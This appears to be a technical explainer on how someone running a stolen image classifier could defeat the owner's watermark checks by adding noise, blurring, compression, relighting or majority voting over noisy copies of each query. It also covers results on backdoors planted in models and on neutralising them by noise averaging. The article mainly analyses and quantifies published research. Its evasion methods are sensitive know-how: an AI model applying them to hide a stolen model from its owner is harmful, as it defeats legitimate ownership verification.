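# Evading model watermark checks by adding noise to queries

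## How do secret inputs identify a stolen model, and where can noise interfere?

A model watermark is an unusual behaviour deliberately built into a machine-learning model so that its owner can recognise copies. The owner picks a set of secret inputs, called triggers, and makes the model answer them in a way that an independently trained model would not. For instance, a classifier that sorts photographs into ten categories might label one particular abstract picture "automobile". If the owner suspects that a rival service runs on a copy, they send it the triggers and measure the hit rate, which is the share of triggers that get the unusual answers. An unrelated model should give those answers only by chance.

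To run the check, the owner needs only the suspect's API, the interface through which any customer sends inputs and receives answers. But the suspect can alter every query before the model processes it. The suspect can add random noise to the pixels, or run the model on many noisy copies and return the majority answer. If the triggers stop working while ordinary customers notice little, the owner has no evidence left.

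### The owner, the thief and the judge

*Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes two ways a customer can steal a model. The thief may obtain the model under licence and resell access to it against the terms, or may never hold the model and instead send many inputs to the owner's API, record the answers and train a new model on them. The second method is called model extraction, and the new model is called a surrogate model.

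A dispute also needs a judge. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a general procedure drawn from 16 ownership schemes. The owner gives the judge the triggers and the expected answers, and the judge sends the triggers to the suspect's API. The suspect does not have to know that a test is under way. The owner must also have published a timestamped cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the triggers and answers without revealing them. Without it, an accuser could study a rival's model, collect inputs that the model gets wrong, and present them afterwards as triggers.

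This section covers marks on models, not marks hidden in their outputs. Under the distinction *SEAL* (2025) draws for language models, content watermarking puts statistical patterns into generated text so that readers can trace its source, but does not protect the model. "Fingerprint" is a looser term. Liu and colleagues use it for triggers that an owner finds in a finished model without retraining it, while Lederer and colleagues use it for marks that reveal which customer leaked a copy. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to any method that establishes a model's identity, including trained-in watermarks.

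### Triggers trained into the model

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a known security flaw as a watermark. A neural network has far more adjustable parameters than its task requires, so an attacker with access to the training can plant a backdoor, a hidden wrong response to chosen inputs. In their scheme, the model's owner plants one deliberately. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label and added two of these images to every training batch of ordinary pictures. The network learned its normal task and memorised the 100 random labels.

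The marked models gave the planted label on all 100 triggers. On ordinary test images they were about as accurate as unmarked models, with 93.8% correct against 93.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 73.7% against 74.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Unmarked models matched 7% of the trigger labels on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, close to the rates of random guessing. The labels are random to keep these matches rare. Nothing in an abstract picture suggests "automobile", so a model that never trained on the picture is unlikely to give that label.

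To verify a claim, the judge checks that the trigger labels are wrong, that they match the earlier commitment, and that the suspect model reproduces nearly all of them. The judge must also keep the triggers secret afterwards, because a thief who learns them can remove the mark by retraining the model on them.

Some schemes use a pattern instead of a fixed list of pictures. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) re-tested eleven schemes, including one in which the owner covers part of any image from one class with a white square and trains the model to give a chosen label whenever the square appears. The owner can then make as many triggers as there are images to stamp.

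Trained-in triggers are well suited to identifying a resold copy of a model. They work much less well against extraction, where the thief trains a surrogate on the original model's answers to queries. Those queries are unlikely to include the owner's abstract trigger pictures, so the surrogate learns the ordinary behaviour but not the trigger responses. Some later schemes tie the trigger responses more closely to ordinary features so that the surrogate learns them too.

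### Wrong answers planted through the API

*DAWN* (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks; Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) moved the marking from the training run to the API. It leaves the owner's model unchanged and falsifies a tiny share of its answers. A thief who trains a surrogate model on these answers in effect embeds the watermark, because the surrogate memorises the false ones too. The owner records the queries that received false answers and uses them as triggers.

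A keyed hash determines which queries receive a false answer. This is a function that turns an input and a secret key into 256 bits. The bits look random to anyone without the key, but the same input always produces the same bits. DAWN splits them in half. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and marks the query if

first half of hash(key, x) < r × 2¹²⁸,

where r is the share of queries that the owner wants to mark. With r at 0.5%, one query in 200 falls below the line. The other 128 bits fix the wrong answer. They serve as the key for a shuffle of the model's highest class probabilities, so that a picture which the model rates 90% "truck" might go back to the client as 90% "frog". The reply has the shape of an ordinary confident prediction.

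Because the rule depends only on the key and the input, a thief gains nothing by repeating a query or comparing answers across several accounts. But changing a single pixel gives the image an unrelated hash, so it will almost certainly receive an unmodified answer. To address this, Szyller and colleagues proposed hashing a coarser code of the input that near-identical images share.

DAWN needs to falsify only a small share of its answers. For six image classifiers, Szyller and colleagues calculated that marking between 0.03% and 0.43% of queries would leave a surrogate with 27 to 109 triggers. That is enough to keep the chance of an accidental match below 2⁻⁶⁴ even with a million registered clients, each with a separate set of triggers to test. Honest customers receive false answers at the same rate as thieves because DAWN does not try to tell them apart. Szyller and colleagues also ran two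 published extraction attacks against protected models, and the surrogates reproduced between 71% and 100% of the false labels.

### How many matches prove a copy

Suppose the suspect model chooses among m classes and has no connection with the owner's. If the trigger labels are random, it matches each with probability of about 1/m. The chance that it matches at least k out of n triggers is then the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

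P = Σ C(n, i) × (1/m)^i × (1 − 1/m)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n.

With 20 triggers, ten classes and a pass mark of ten matches, an unrelated model passes about 7 times in a million. The probability of exactly ten matches is 184,756 × 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or 6.4 in a million, and the probabilities of eleven or more add another 0.7. Fewer matches are needed when there are more classes. With 1,000 classes, three matches out of 20 happen by chance only about once in a million.

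The assumption of 1/m holds up well for random labels. Lukas and colleagues ran 100 sets of 100 triggers each on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models to find the hit rate that only 5% of unmarked models would exceed. It was 15.0% for Adi's scheme and 16.4% for DAWN, close to the binomial formula's prediction of about 15%. But for one scheme whose triggers are slightly altered images with their correct labels, the rate was 53%, because ordinary models often classify such images correctly. The assumption also fails if the accuser is dishonest. Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can craft triggers on which many independent models make the same mistake, and can commit to them in advance.

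A thief can escape this test by pushing the hit rate below the pass mark, even if some triggers still work. In the example of 20 triggers and a pass mark of ten, a copy that still answers 70% of triggers in the planted way escapes only 2% of the time. At 40% it escapes about 75% of the time, and at 30% it escapes 95% of the time, although it still responds to three times as many triggers as an unrelated model would.

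Liu and colleagues compare two thresholds the judge could use to decide whether a model is stolen. The low one is taken from the best score among unrelated models, and the high one from the worst score among known copies. The low threshold makes evasion harder but false accusations more likely, and the high one does the reverse. They think an average of the two kinds of score is the most sensible choice in practice.

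The owner can answer a lower hit rate with more queries. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, estimate how many with a standard formula for the size of a statistical test:

N = 2(Z_{α/2} + Z_β)² / d²

Here α is the accepted risk of accusing an innocent model, β is that of missing a copy, and d is the hit rate. Xu and colleagues leave out triggers that unmarked models already answer in the planted way, so their d is roughly the hit rate above chance. The Z values convert the two risks into distances along a bell curve, and are 3.89 for α = 0.0001 and 2.33 for β = 0.01. The square of their sum is 38.65. Doubling that gives 77.3, and dividing by d² gives the number of queries the owner needs, which is 7,730 at d = 0.1. Halving the hit rate quadruples this number, so the owner needs about 310 queries at d = 0.5 and 773,000 at d = 0.01.

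These counts are probably too high in absolute terms. The formula expects d in units of standard deviations, but Xu and colleagues enter the hit rate directly. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most one half, so this substitution inflates N at least fourfold. Under the usual normal approximation, a judge applying a binomial test to a ten-class model needs a little over 400 queries to distinguish a 20% hit rate from the 10% expected by chance, at the same error risks. The inverse-square growth in N remains as long as chance accounts for most of the matches, but N grows more slowly when there are many classes and chance matches are rare.

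Even so, the growth can put a proof out of reach. On a set of bird photographs in 200 classes, Xu and colleagues subjected several watermarks to a range of extraction attacks and recorded the lowest hit rate that each one fell to. DAWN fell to 0.24%, for which they report a need of 6.7 million queries, and their own scheme to 25.6%, for which they report 590. (Both counts are half of what the printed formula gives, which leaves the comparison intact.)

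An owner who relies on DAWN has a limited supply of triggers. In Szyller and colleagues' calculations, a surrogate carries at most 109, and sending the same trigger to the same model twice yields no new evidence. If a thief lowers the hit rate on 109 triggers to 15% in a ten-class task, the judge counts about 16 matches, compared with 11 expected by chance. More than 5% of unrelated models would match at least as many. A scheme that stamps a pattern on images can keep producing new triggers, but sending a long series of them costs money and may attract the suspect's attention.

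### Where noise can enter

Noise can interfere with this process at two moments, and the thief's position differs between them.

In serving-time evasion, the thief has a watermarked model and alters queries before they reach it. Suppose the judge sends an abstract picture that the owner trained the model to call "automobile". The thief's server first adds a little random noise to every pixel. The picture no longer resembles the memorised one closely enough, so the model labels it "bird" and the judge records a miss. The watermark is still in the model, which would label the clean picture "automobile". Lukas and colleagues list this as input noising, alongside blurring and JPEG compression, and none of these methods requires retraining. A thief can use it with a resold copy or with a surrogate that has learned DAWN's false labels.

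In extraction-time evasion, the thief does not yet have a model and alters the queries sent to the owner's API. Suppose the thief needs a label for a photograph of a truck, but DAWN's hash marks that photograph and the API returns "frog". If the thief asks only once, the surrogate is trained on "frog" and picks up the watermark. If the thief instead sends five slightly different versions of the photograph, the API will probably return "frog" once and "truck" four times, and the thief keeps "truck". If each version has its own hash and the owner marks 0.5% of queries, three or more of the five will be marked for only about one photograph in 800,000. Lukas and colleagues' smooth retraining attack uses this principle, averaging the API's answers over randomly cropped or shifted versions of each image. DAWN's design assumes that a thief has no expectation about the right answer and accepts whatever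 the API returns, but querying near-copies gives the thief such an expectation.

The two evasions need different amounts of noise. The smallest change is enough to evade a plain hash, since any change produces a new hash. Noise added at serving time has to be large enough to change an answer the model has memorised, and that much noise may also change correct answers to ordinary pictures.

They also have drawbacks at different stages. Using five versions of every photograph means sending five times as many queries to the owner's API, but the thief sends them only once, and a surrogate that never learned the watermark can then serve customers without any noise. A thief who adds noise at serving time cannot easily tell the judge's queries from a customer's. Unless a filter can pick out the triggers, the thief has to add noise to every query for as long as the service runs, and any errors it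 causes will also affect paying customers.

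## What does noise on every query do to triggers and to ordinary answers?

In the simplest serving-time evasion, the thief adds noise to each query once and returns the model's answer. The thief needs no training data and doesn't need to know how the owner marked the model, but the service must stay accurate enough to sell. A useful experiment therefore measures both the trigger hit rate and the accuracy on ordinary inputs at the same noise level. Some of the best-known results include only the hit rate.

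### What each operation removes from a picture

In 2021 Lukas and colleagues tested seven operations that a thief could run on an input before classifying it. One is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel value, and they tried standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.2. If black is 0 and white is 1, the strongest setting moves a typical pixel by roughly a sixth of the range. An object in a photograph covers many pixels, and random shifts tend to cancel out over an area, so its outline survives. Noise more easily disrupts a trigger that depends on the precise values of many pixels.

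Several operations remove fine detail. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbourhood. Quantization cuts the number of brightness levels, to between 8 and 32 in these tests, so rounding removes small differences in brightness. Feature squeezing is a variant of quantization with different rounding points. JPEG compression describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine waves and stores the fine ones less precisely.

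In *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis*, Liu, Wu and Zhang (2022) explain why these filters should affect some triggers more than others. Neural networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones and usually tolerate disturbances to the coarse ones better. A trigger pattern made of fine waves is hard to see but easy to erase, while one made of coarse waves lasts longer but may visibly distort the picture. As a compromise, they put the pattern in the middle-to-low frequencies.

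Kallas and Furon (2022) report an extreme case in *ROSE*. They tested an earlier scheme whose triggers differ from training images in only a few pixels, and it failed when images were JPEG-compressed before reaching the classifier.

Flipping mirrors the picture. This reduces ordinary accuracy only a little, because image classifiers usually train on mirrored copies as well, but it moves a pattern that the owner always stamps in the top left corner to the other side. The last operation uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. If the autoencoder was trained only on ordinary pictures, it should reproduce ordinary content well but fail to reproduce an odd pattern or an artificial noise mask.

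### Random noise against DAWN's triggers

An appendix to DAWN gives hit rates over a wide range of noise. Szyller and colleagues proposed that the judge add noise to the triggers, because a thief could otherwise store every picture sent to the owner's API and give a different answer whenever an exact copy comes back. They measured how much noise the surrogates tolerate. The hit rates apply equally when a thief adds the noise, because the model receives the same noisy picture.

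| Surrogate model | Ordinary accuracy, no noise | Hit rate, no noise | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 78.9% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% | 53.8% |
| GTSRB, small network | 61.4% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 61.0% | 71.2% | 51.4% | 19.8% | 7.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 97.7% | 72.5% | 54.9% | 21.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 88.4% | 100% | 92.1% | 39.6% | 19.1% |
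| Caltech-256, ResNet | 72.0% | 93.5% | 51.6% | 6.5% | 0% |

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, GTSRB a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Caltech-256 a set of objects in 256 classes. ResNet is a family of larger networks. (The GTSRB ResNet's starting point is doubtful, since the main results of the same paper put its hit rate at 100%.)

Szyller and colleagues treat any hit rate above 50% as proof of copying. By that rule, the judge identifies all six copies at noise 0.25 but only the MNIST model at 0.5. The MNIST digits may hold up better because they are light strokes on a dark background, and noise of a given size obscures such high-contrast images less than it obscures photographs.

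But a hit rate below 50% does not clear the thief. The CIFAR-10 ResNet carries about 100 triggers, and at noise 0.5 it still gives the planted answer to about 40 of them. An unrelated ten-class model would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching that many, which is strong evidence even if the judge has to test the triggers of a million API clients. At noise 0.75 the model matches about 19, which an unrelated model would do a few times in a thousand. The thief needs the higher noise level to be safe from a judge who uses a statistical test instead of a fixed 50% threshold.

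The Caltech model shows the same gap. Its hit rates are consistent with a set of 31 triggers, so the 19.4% that Szyller and colleagues measured at noise 0.4 would be six matches. With 256 classes, six or more triggers would match by chance about twice in a billion trials.

The appendix does not give accuracy on ordinary queries at any of these noise levels, and the accuracy column in the table is for pictures without added noise, so the effect on ordinary answers is unknown. The appendix also does not state the noise distribution or the pixel scale. If 0.5 is a standard deviation on a scale from black to white, the noise would hide most of the detail in a small photograph, and customers would probably get many wrong answers.

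### Filters under a limit on lost accuracy

Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the hit rate fell below the scheme's threshold and the model lost no more than five percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Their models started at 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Both the attacker and the defender could choose their best settings. Under these rules, preprocessing often lowered the hit rate, but usually not by enough for the attack to succeed.

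On CIFAR-10, blurring and autoencoder reconstruction defeated both Adi's abstract pictures and a scheme that adds one fixed, random-looking mask to every trigger. On ImageNet, blurring defeated neither scheme. Lukas and colleagues did not try reconstruction there because they knew of no autoencoder good enough for such detailed pictures.

Ten of the eleven schemes survived blurring with a Gaussian filter on both datasets, including the white square, Adi's pictures and the fixed mask. The blur that succeeded against Adi's pictures and the fixed mask was therefore presumably a mean or median filter. Frontier stitching failed on CIFAR-10. Its triggers are slightly altered and correctly labelled, and the owner places them close to the boundary between two classes. Three of the ten survivors keep the mark in the model's weights or internal activations, so their survival is little evidence of how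 blurring affects triggers.

This was a weak test of blurring. The filter's standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. If the unit is pixels, as is usual, then even at 0.3 each adjacent pixel gets less than half a percent of the central pixel's weight, and the picture hardly changes.

The difference between the two datasets comes partly from the thresholds. On CIFAR-10, a thief has to push the hit rate below 15.0% to evade Adi's scheme, but only below 48.7% to evade the fixed mask. On ImageNet, where chance matches are much rarer, the thresholds are 0.66% and 2.3%. Cutting the hit rate to 10% would therefore be enough to evade either scheme on CIFAR-10 but neither on ImageNet. This makes evasion much harder on a model with many classes, even if noise harms its triggers just as badly.

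These experiments do not report each operation's hit rate alongside the accuracy lost. They show only that the successful operations lowered accuracy by at most five points. Lukas and colleagues also count DAWN as vulnerable to preprocessing, but preprocessing had little to do with that result, because their thief first had to extract a surrogate model, and the extraction attack had already removed the watermark.

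Kallas and Furon measured ordinary accuracy and the trigger hit rate under JPEG compression. Their triggers are much like DAWN's, ordinary training images with wrong labels. However, the owner plants them during training, and a cryptographic hash of the whole set determines the labels. With 128 triggers in a CIFAR-10 model, ordinary accuracy was 82.7% and the hit rate was 85.1% under light compression (quality 95). These fell to 79.7% and 75.8% at quality 75, and to 77.4% and 57.8% at quality 55, the heaviest setting they tried.

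From the lightest compression setting to the heaviest, the hit rate on triggers fell by 27 points and accuracy on ordinary queries fell by 5, so compression harmed the triggers about five times as much. The evasion still failed, because the hit rate at the heaviest setting was 57.8%. Kallas and Furon put the pass mark at 25% of 128 triggers for a judge who tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of error, and an unrelated model would reach 57.8% with a probability of about 2⁻¹³¹. If the five-to-one ratio held at heavier compression, the thief would have to give up roughly six more points of accuracy to get below the pass mark, which would leave a model with about 71% accuracy.

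The effect also depends on the original model. Kallas and Furon marked a larger network that was pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. At compression quality 55, it kept 83.1% accuracy and an 81.2% hit rate with the same number of triggers. On MNIST, compression had almost no effect.

### Relighting the picture

A thief can also choose the disturbance deliberately. In 2022 Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Vulnerability of DNN Watermarking*, introduced AdvNP, an attack that changes the apparent lighting of each picture. It treats a picture as the product of surface colour and shading, where the shading depends on the shape of the surface (N) and on nine numbers that describe the light (L). Swapping the light L for a new light L′ gives

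new picture = old picture × f(N, L′) / f(N, L),

where f is the shading function. The attack searches for the L′ that moves the picture furthest in the network's internal representation, while no lighting number may change by more than a set limit ε. The search uses no information about the triggers. The limit ε is also the only thing in this formula that protects ordinary pictures.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on face recognition and ImageNet classification, with four types of trigger. The table gives their results for VGG16, a widely used image network. The tests with a physical emoji sticker as the trigger used a separate set of photographs.

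| Trigger | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Hit rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures (Adi's scheme) | 60% → 50% | 94% → 5% |
| Text stamped on the image | 64% → 55% | 92% → 68% |
| Frontier stitching | 62% → 50% | 94% → 60% |
| Sticker in the scene | 90% → 85% | 92% → 87% |
| Sticker, relighting plus image scaling | 90% → 50% | 92% → 26% |

Abstract pictures were by far the most fragile triggers. Across twelve combinations of dataset, network and training mixture, relighting cut their hit rate to between 3% and 12%. Stamped text held up much better. For faces, Wang and colleagues lowered its hit rate further, from 50% to 33% on VGG16, by locating the text and concentrating the change there, but this also cut ordinary accuracy from 72% to 62%.

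Wang and colleagues describe the attack as preserving the model's function, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. In every test on abstract pictures, stamped text and frontier stitching, it lowered ordinary accuracy by at least eight points, more than the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues used.

Comparing the hit rates with the thresholds from Lukas and colleagues also changes the ranking of the triggers. The abstract pictures keep a hit rate of only 5%, but that is well above the 0.66% threshold for Adi's scheme on ImageNet. With random labels and 1,000 classes, five or more matches in 100 triggers would happen by chance less than once in ten million trials. Frontier stitching keeps a hit rate of 60% to 71% on ImageNet, which is below its threshold of 71.6%. That threshold is high because unmarked models often match its correctly labelled triggers. So relighting may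 defeat frontier stitching but leave the abstract pictures usable as evidence. This comparison is approximate because the thresholds come from different models.

The sticker behaves differently because the model recognises it in much the same way as other objects in the scene. Relighting alone barely weakened it. Adding image scaling cut the hit rate to 25–35% on the four networks, but also cut ordinary accuracy to 45–50%.

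Some disturbances harm ordinary answers more than triggers. When Wang and colleagues ran a denoising network over the relit faces, ordinary accuracy fell from 58–72% to 4–8%, while 13–31% of the stamped-text triggers still worked.

### Distance from the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label, separated by borders called decision boundaries. Noise changes the classifier's answer when it moves a picture across a boundary. The thief therefore wants triggers to lie closer to a boundary than ordinary pictures do.

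Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat and lies at distance d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value has that same standard deviation along any single direction, including the one that leads to the boundary. The chance of crossing is

P = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A picture at a distance of 2σ crosses 2.3% of the time, and one at half of σ crosses 31% of the time. The chance never exceeds one half, because half of all noise points away from the boundary.

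A memorised trigger may be much more sensitive to noise than an ordinary picture. If the model gives the planted label only inside a small ball of radius r around the trigger, a step longer than r in any direction changes the label. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the total length of the noise is close to σ√3,072, or about 55σ. Once 55σ exceeds r, nearly every noisy copy lands outside the ball. At that noise level, an ordinary picture at distance r from a flat boundary would still be about 55 standard deviations away from it and would practically never change its label. Noise can therefore break a memorised trigger at a level that leaves ordinary answers unchanged, because the shape of the region matters as much as the distance to its nearest edge.

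DAWN's results fit the ball better than the half-space, though real regions are not exactly either shape. If every boundary were flat, noise could remove at most about half of the original hits, but the Caltech model's hit rate fell from 93.5% to zero. Very strong noise can also make a model misread everything, which would contribute to the drop. Szyller and colleagues found further evidence in the activity of the network's last hidden layer, where the mislabelled pictures were scattered among correctly labelled ones. They concluded that the model had learned each trigger as an individual exception.

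A perfect score on clean triggers does not show how large these regions are. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) applied eleven watermarking schemes to models for five datasets, and most of the 55 models gave the planted answer to more than 99% of clean triggers. DAWN's MNIST model and CIFAR-10 ResNet both scored 100% on clean triggers, but at noise 0.5 the MNIST model scored 92.3% and the ResNet 39.6%.

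Lee and colleagues also point out that owners deliberately draw triggers from a different distribution than the training images. An abstract picture has few training examples near it, so little extends the planted label beyond the picture itself. But the model sees a stamped pattern on many images, so it can learn to give the planted label to any picture in which the pattern is still legible. This fits the relighting results, where stamped text kept most of its hits and abstract pictures lost nearly all of theirs.

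Owners can widen the range of inputs that set off the watermark by training the model on disturbed triggers. Wang and colleagues added copies of the triggers with altered lighting to the training set of a face-recognition model. Under attack, the hit rate rose from 10% to 86% for abstract pictures, but only from 50% to 55% for stamped text. However, the owner has to guess the type of disturbance in advance, and the wider range may also include ordinary inputs.

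If the server draws new random noise for every query, the judge can send the same trigger many times and see how the answers vary. Blurring, compression and flipping do not have this weakness. A hit rate of 40% could mean that two-fifths of the triggers always work, or that every trigger works two-fifths of the time. Repeated queries would distinguish these cases, which Szyller and colleagues' figures do not. If the planted label is the most common answer to each trigger, the judge can recover it by counting replies, and a thief who takes a majority vote over noisy copies would return it too.

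## Does majority voting erase a trigger or preserve it?

A thief who adds noise to each query once loses accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose the model labels 80% of the noisy copies of a truck photograph "truck" and the rest "car". A server that classifies one noisy copy gets this photograph wrong a fifth of the time, while one that classifies 15 and returns the most common label gets it wrong about once in 240 attempts. Voting therefore lets the thief use stronger noise for the same loss of accuracy, although each query now requires 15 runs of the model.

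The vote also restores a trigger's watermark response (the unusual answer that the owner planted) if most noisy copies of the trigger still produce it.

### How the vote works

Researchers call this procedure randomized smoothing. They developed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. For a query x, the server does the following:

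1. It draws N random noise vectors, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value.
2. It adds each vector to a separate copy of x.
3. It runs the model f on all N copies.
4. It returns the label that occurs most often.

As N grows, the answer settles on

g(x) = the label y with the largest P(f(x + ε) = y),

where ε is the random noise. The model's answer to the clean picture has no special weight here. A model can give the watermark response to every clean trigger and still lose every vote, if its noisy copies mostly get some other label.

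With two possible labels, the chance that the watermark response wins is a binomial sum. If it appears in a share p of the noisy copies, it wins a vote over 15 copies with probability

P = Σ C(15, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(15−i), summed from i = 8 to 15.

At p = 60% this gives 79%, and at p = 40% it gives 21%. With 101 copies the figures are 98% and 2%. The vote amplifies whichever label is more common around the input, and more copies strengthen the effect.

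With more than two labels, the watermark response can win without a majority. Suppose it appears in 30% of copies and the other 70% are split evenly among nine labels. Each rival has less than 8%, so the watermark response wins almost every vote over 100 copies. But if the model tends to label any noisy picture "bird", a watermark response at 40% loses to "bird" at 45%. The outcome therefore depends on how the other answers are distributed as well as on how often the trigger works.

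### What an average hit rate hides

Most experiments report one hit rate for a whole set of triggers under noise, which is not enough to predict the result of a majority vote. The table shows four ways a set of triggers could produce a 40% hit rate on single noisy copies in a ten-class task, and how voting would affect each.

| How the triggers respond to noise | One noisy copy | Vote over 15 | Vote over 101 |
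|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of triggers always work, the rest never do | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Every trigger works in 40% of copies, and the other copies all get the same rival label | 40% | 21% | 2% |
| Every trigger works in 40% of copies, and the other copies spread evenly over nine labels | 40% | about 91% | nearly 100% |
| Half of the triggers work in 70% of copies and half in 10%, with one rival label | 40% | 47.5% | 50% |

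DAWN's CIFAR-10 ResNet has a hit rate of about 40% at noise 0.5, which is consistent with any of these rows. A majority vote over 101 noisy copies of each trigger might leave only two matches among the roughly 100 triggers, fewer than an unrelated model would produce by chance, or it might leave nearly all of them.

Voting also changes what the judge can learn by repeating a query. In the second row of the table, each trigger gets the watermark response in 40% of replies if the server adds noise once per query, but in only 2% if it takes a majority vote over 101 noisy copies. Voting therefore hides the watermark better than noise alone when the watermark response loses the vote, and worse when it wins.

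### The distance within which an answer cannot change

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how far an input can move before the result of a vote can change. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies of x that get the most common label, and p_B the share that get the runner-up. The vote returns the same label for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. R is the certified radius, measured as straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

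With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this equals a shift of about 3 of the 255 brightness steps in all 3,072 values. The formula does not depend on the model's internal workings. It is also tight, meaning no larger radius would hold for every model with the same p_A and p_B.

A server cannot observe p_A, so it has to estimate it from a limited number of copies. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces p_A with a cautious lower limit calculated from the vote count. Large radii therefore require many copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, 15 copies support a radius of only 0.33σ at 99.9% confidence, 100 copies support 1.5σ, and 10,000 support 3.2σ. A thief doesn't need this proof, as long as the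 vote produces the label the thief wants.

The formula applies whether or not the winning label is correct. Suppose a trigger is a truck photograph plus a faint mask that moves the picture by 0.5. If "truck" wins around the clean photograph with a certified radius of 0.64, the vote must also return "truck" for the trigger, so the evasion is certain to work. But if the watermark response wins 90% of the noisy copies of the trigger and the runner-up wins 10%, the formula certifies the watermark response instead. The server would then return it even if the thief moved the trigger by up to 0.64 in any direction before the vote.

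Both cannot be true of the same pair of pictures. If two certified balls with different labels overlapped, the vote would have to return two labels for any picture in the overlap. The distance between the truck photograph and the trigger is therefore at least the sum of their certified radii.

### A theorem about neutralising hidden backdoors

The most general argument in the thief's favour comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which considers a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a model. The researchers proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. With a secret key, the company can then flip the model's answer by slightly changing any input. Since the customer cannot detect the backdoor, the researchers looked for a way to disable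 it without finding it first. In an ownership dispute, the thief is in the customer's position, wanting to disable a backdoor that the owner planted.

Their method, which they call immunization, averages the model's output over noisy copies of the input. The output must be a number between −1 and 1. Writing h for the original model and h̃ for the averaged one, they proved two inequalities:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖

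error(h̃) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d

The first result limits how much the averaged output can differ between two inputs x and y. It holds for any model with bounded output, even one trained maliciously. If y is a backdoored version of x and is close enough to x, their averaged outputs must be nearly the same.

The second inequality limits the loss of accuracy. It assumes that the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the inputs are spread uniformly over a region of finite volume. These assumptions concern the task rather than the model, because the customer has no reason to trust the model. Here d is the number of input values, and the error is the average absolute difference from the correct answer.

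The protected distance is short. The constant e√2 is about 3.84, and two outputs between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the first inequality gives no information once the inputs are more than 0.52σ apart. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of the same form with 0.80 in place of 3.84, for outputs of at most 1, so part of the limit comes from the method of proof. But in both versions the distance grows only in proportion to σ, and so does the loss of accuracy.

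In an example from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the original error has a small upper bound, and the noise level σ is that bound times the fourth root of d, the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10-sized input and an error bound of 0.05, σ is about 0.37 and the error bound triples to 0.15. The averaged output then changes by at most a quarter between inputs up to 0.024 apart. Changing one colour value in one pixel by 6 out of 255 brightness steps moves an input that far.

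Estimating the average also takes many noisy copies of each query. Their bound on sampling error implies about 106,000 copies to get within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence, or about 1,060 to get within 0.1. A thief who only wants to know which label ranks first needs far fewer.

Averaging outputs can also give a different result from counting votes. Suppose a model gives the watermark response with full confidence (+1) in 40% of noisy copies and the ordinary answer with moderate confidence (−0.5) in the other 60%. The ordinary answer wins the vote, but the average is +0.1, which favours the watermark response. Models often give memorised answers with high confidence, so a thief would generally do better counting votes than averaging. The theorem applies to vote counting only when the model outputs a bare label, −1 or +1.

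How much the theorem helps a thief depends on the kind of trigger. The theorem applies best to a faint mask on an ordinary picture, because the unmarked picture is close by and has a sensible answer. Adi's triggers are abstract pictures, with no ordinary picture nearby whose answer they could share. DAWN's triggers are ordinary pictures with false labels, so there is no unmarked version for the first inequality to compare them with. The second inequality doesn't solve this problem, because it limits only the average error over all inputs, which still allows wrong answers on a hundred chosen ones.

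### When the backdoor is larger than the noise

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the defence works only if the customer knows roughly how far the backdoor moves an input. A company that knows σ can plant a backdoor that makes larger changes. The customer can respond by adding more noise, but at some point the noise also ruins the answers to ordinary inputs.

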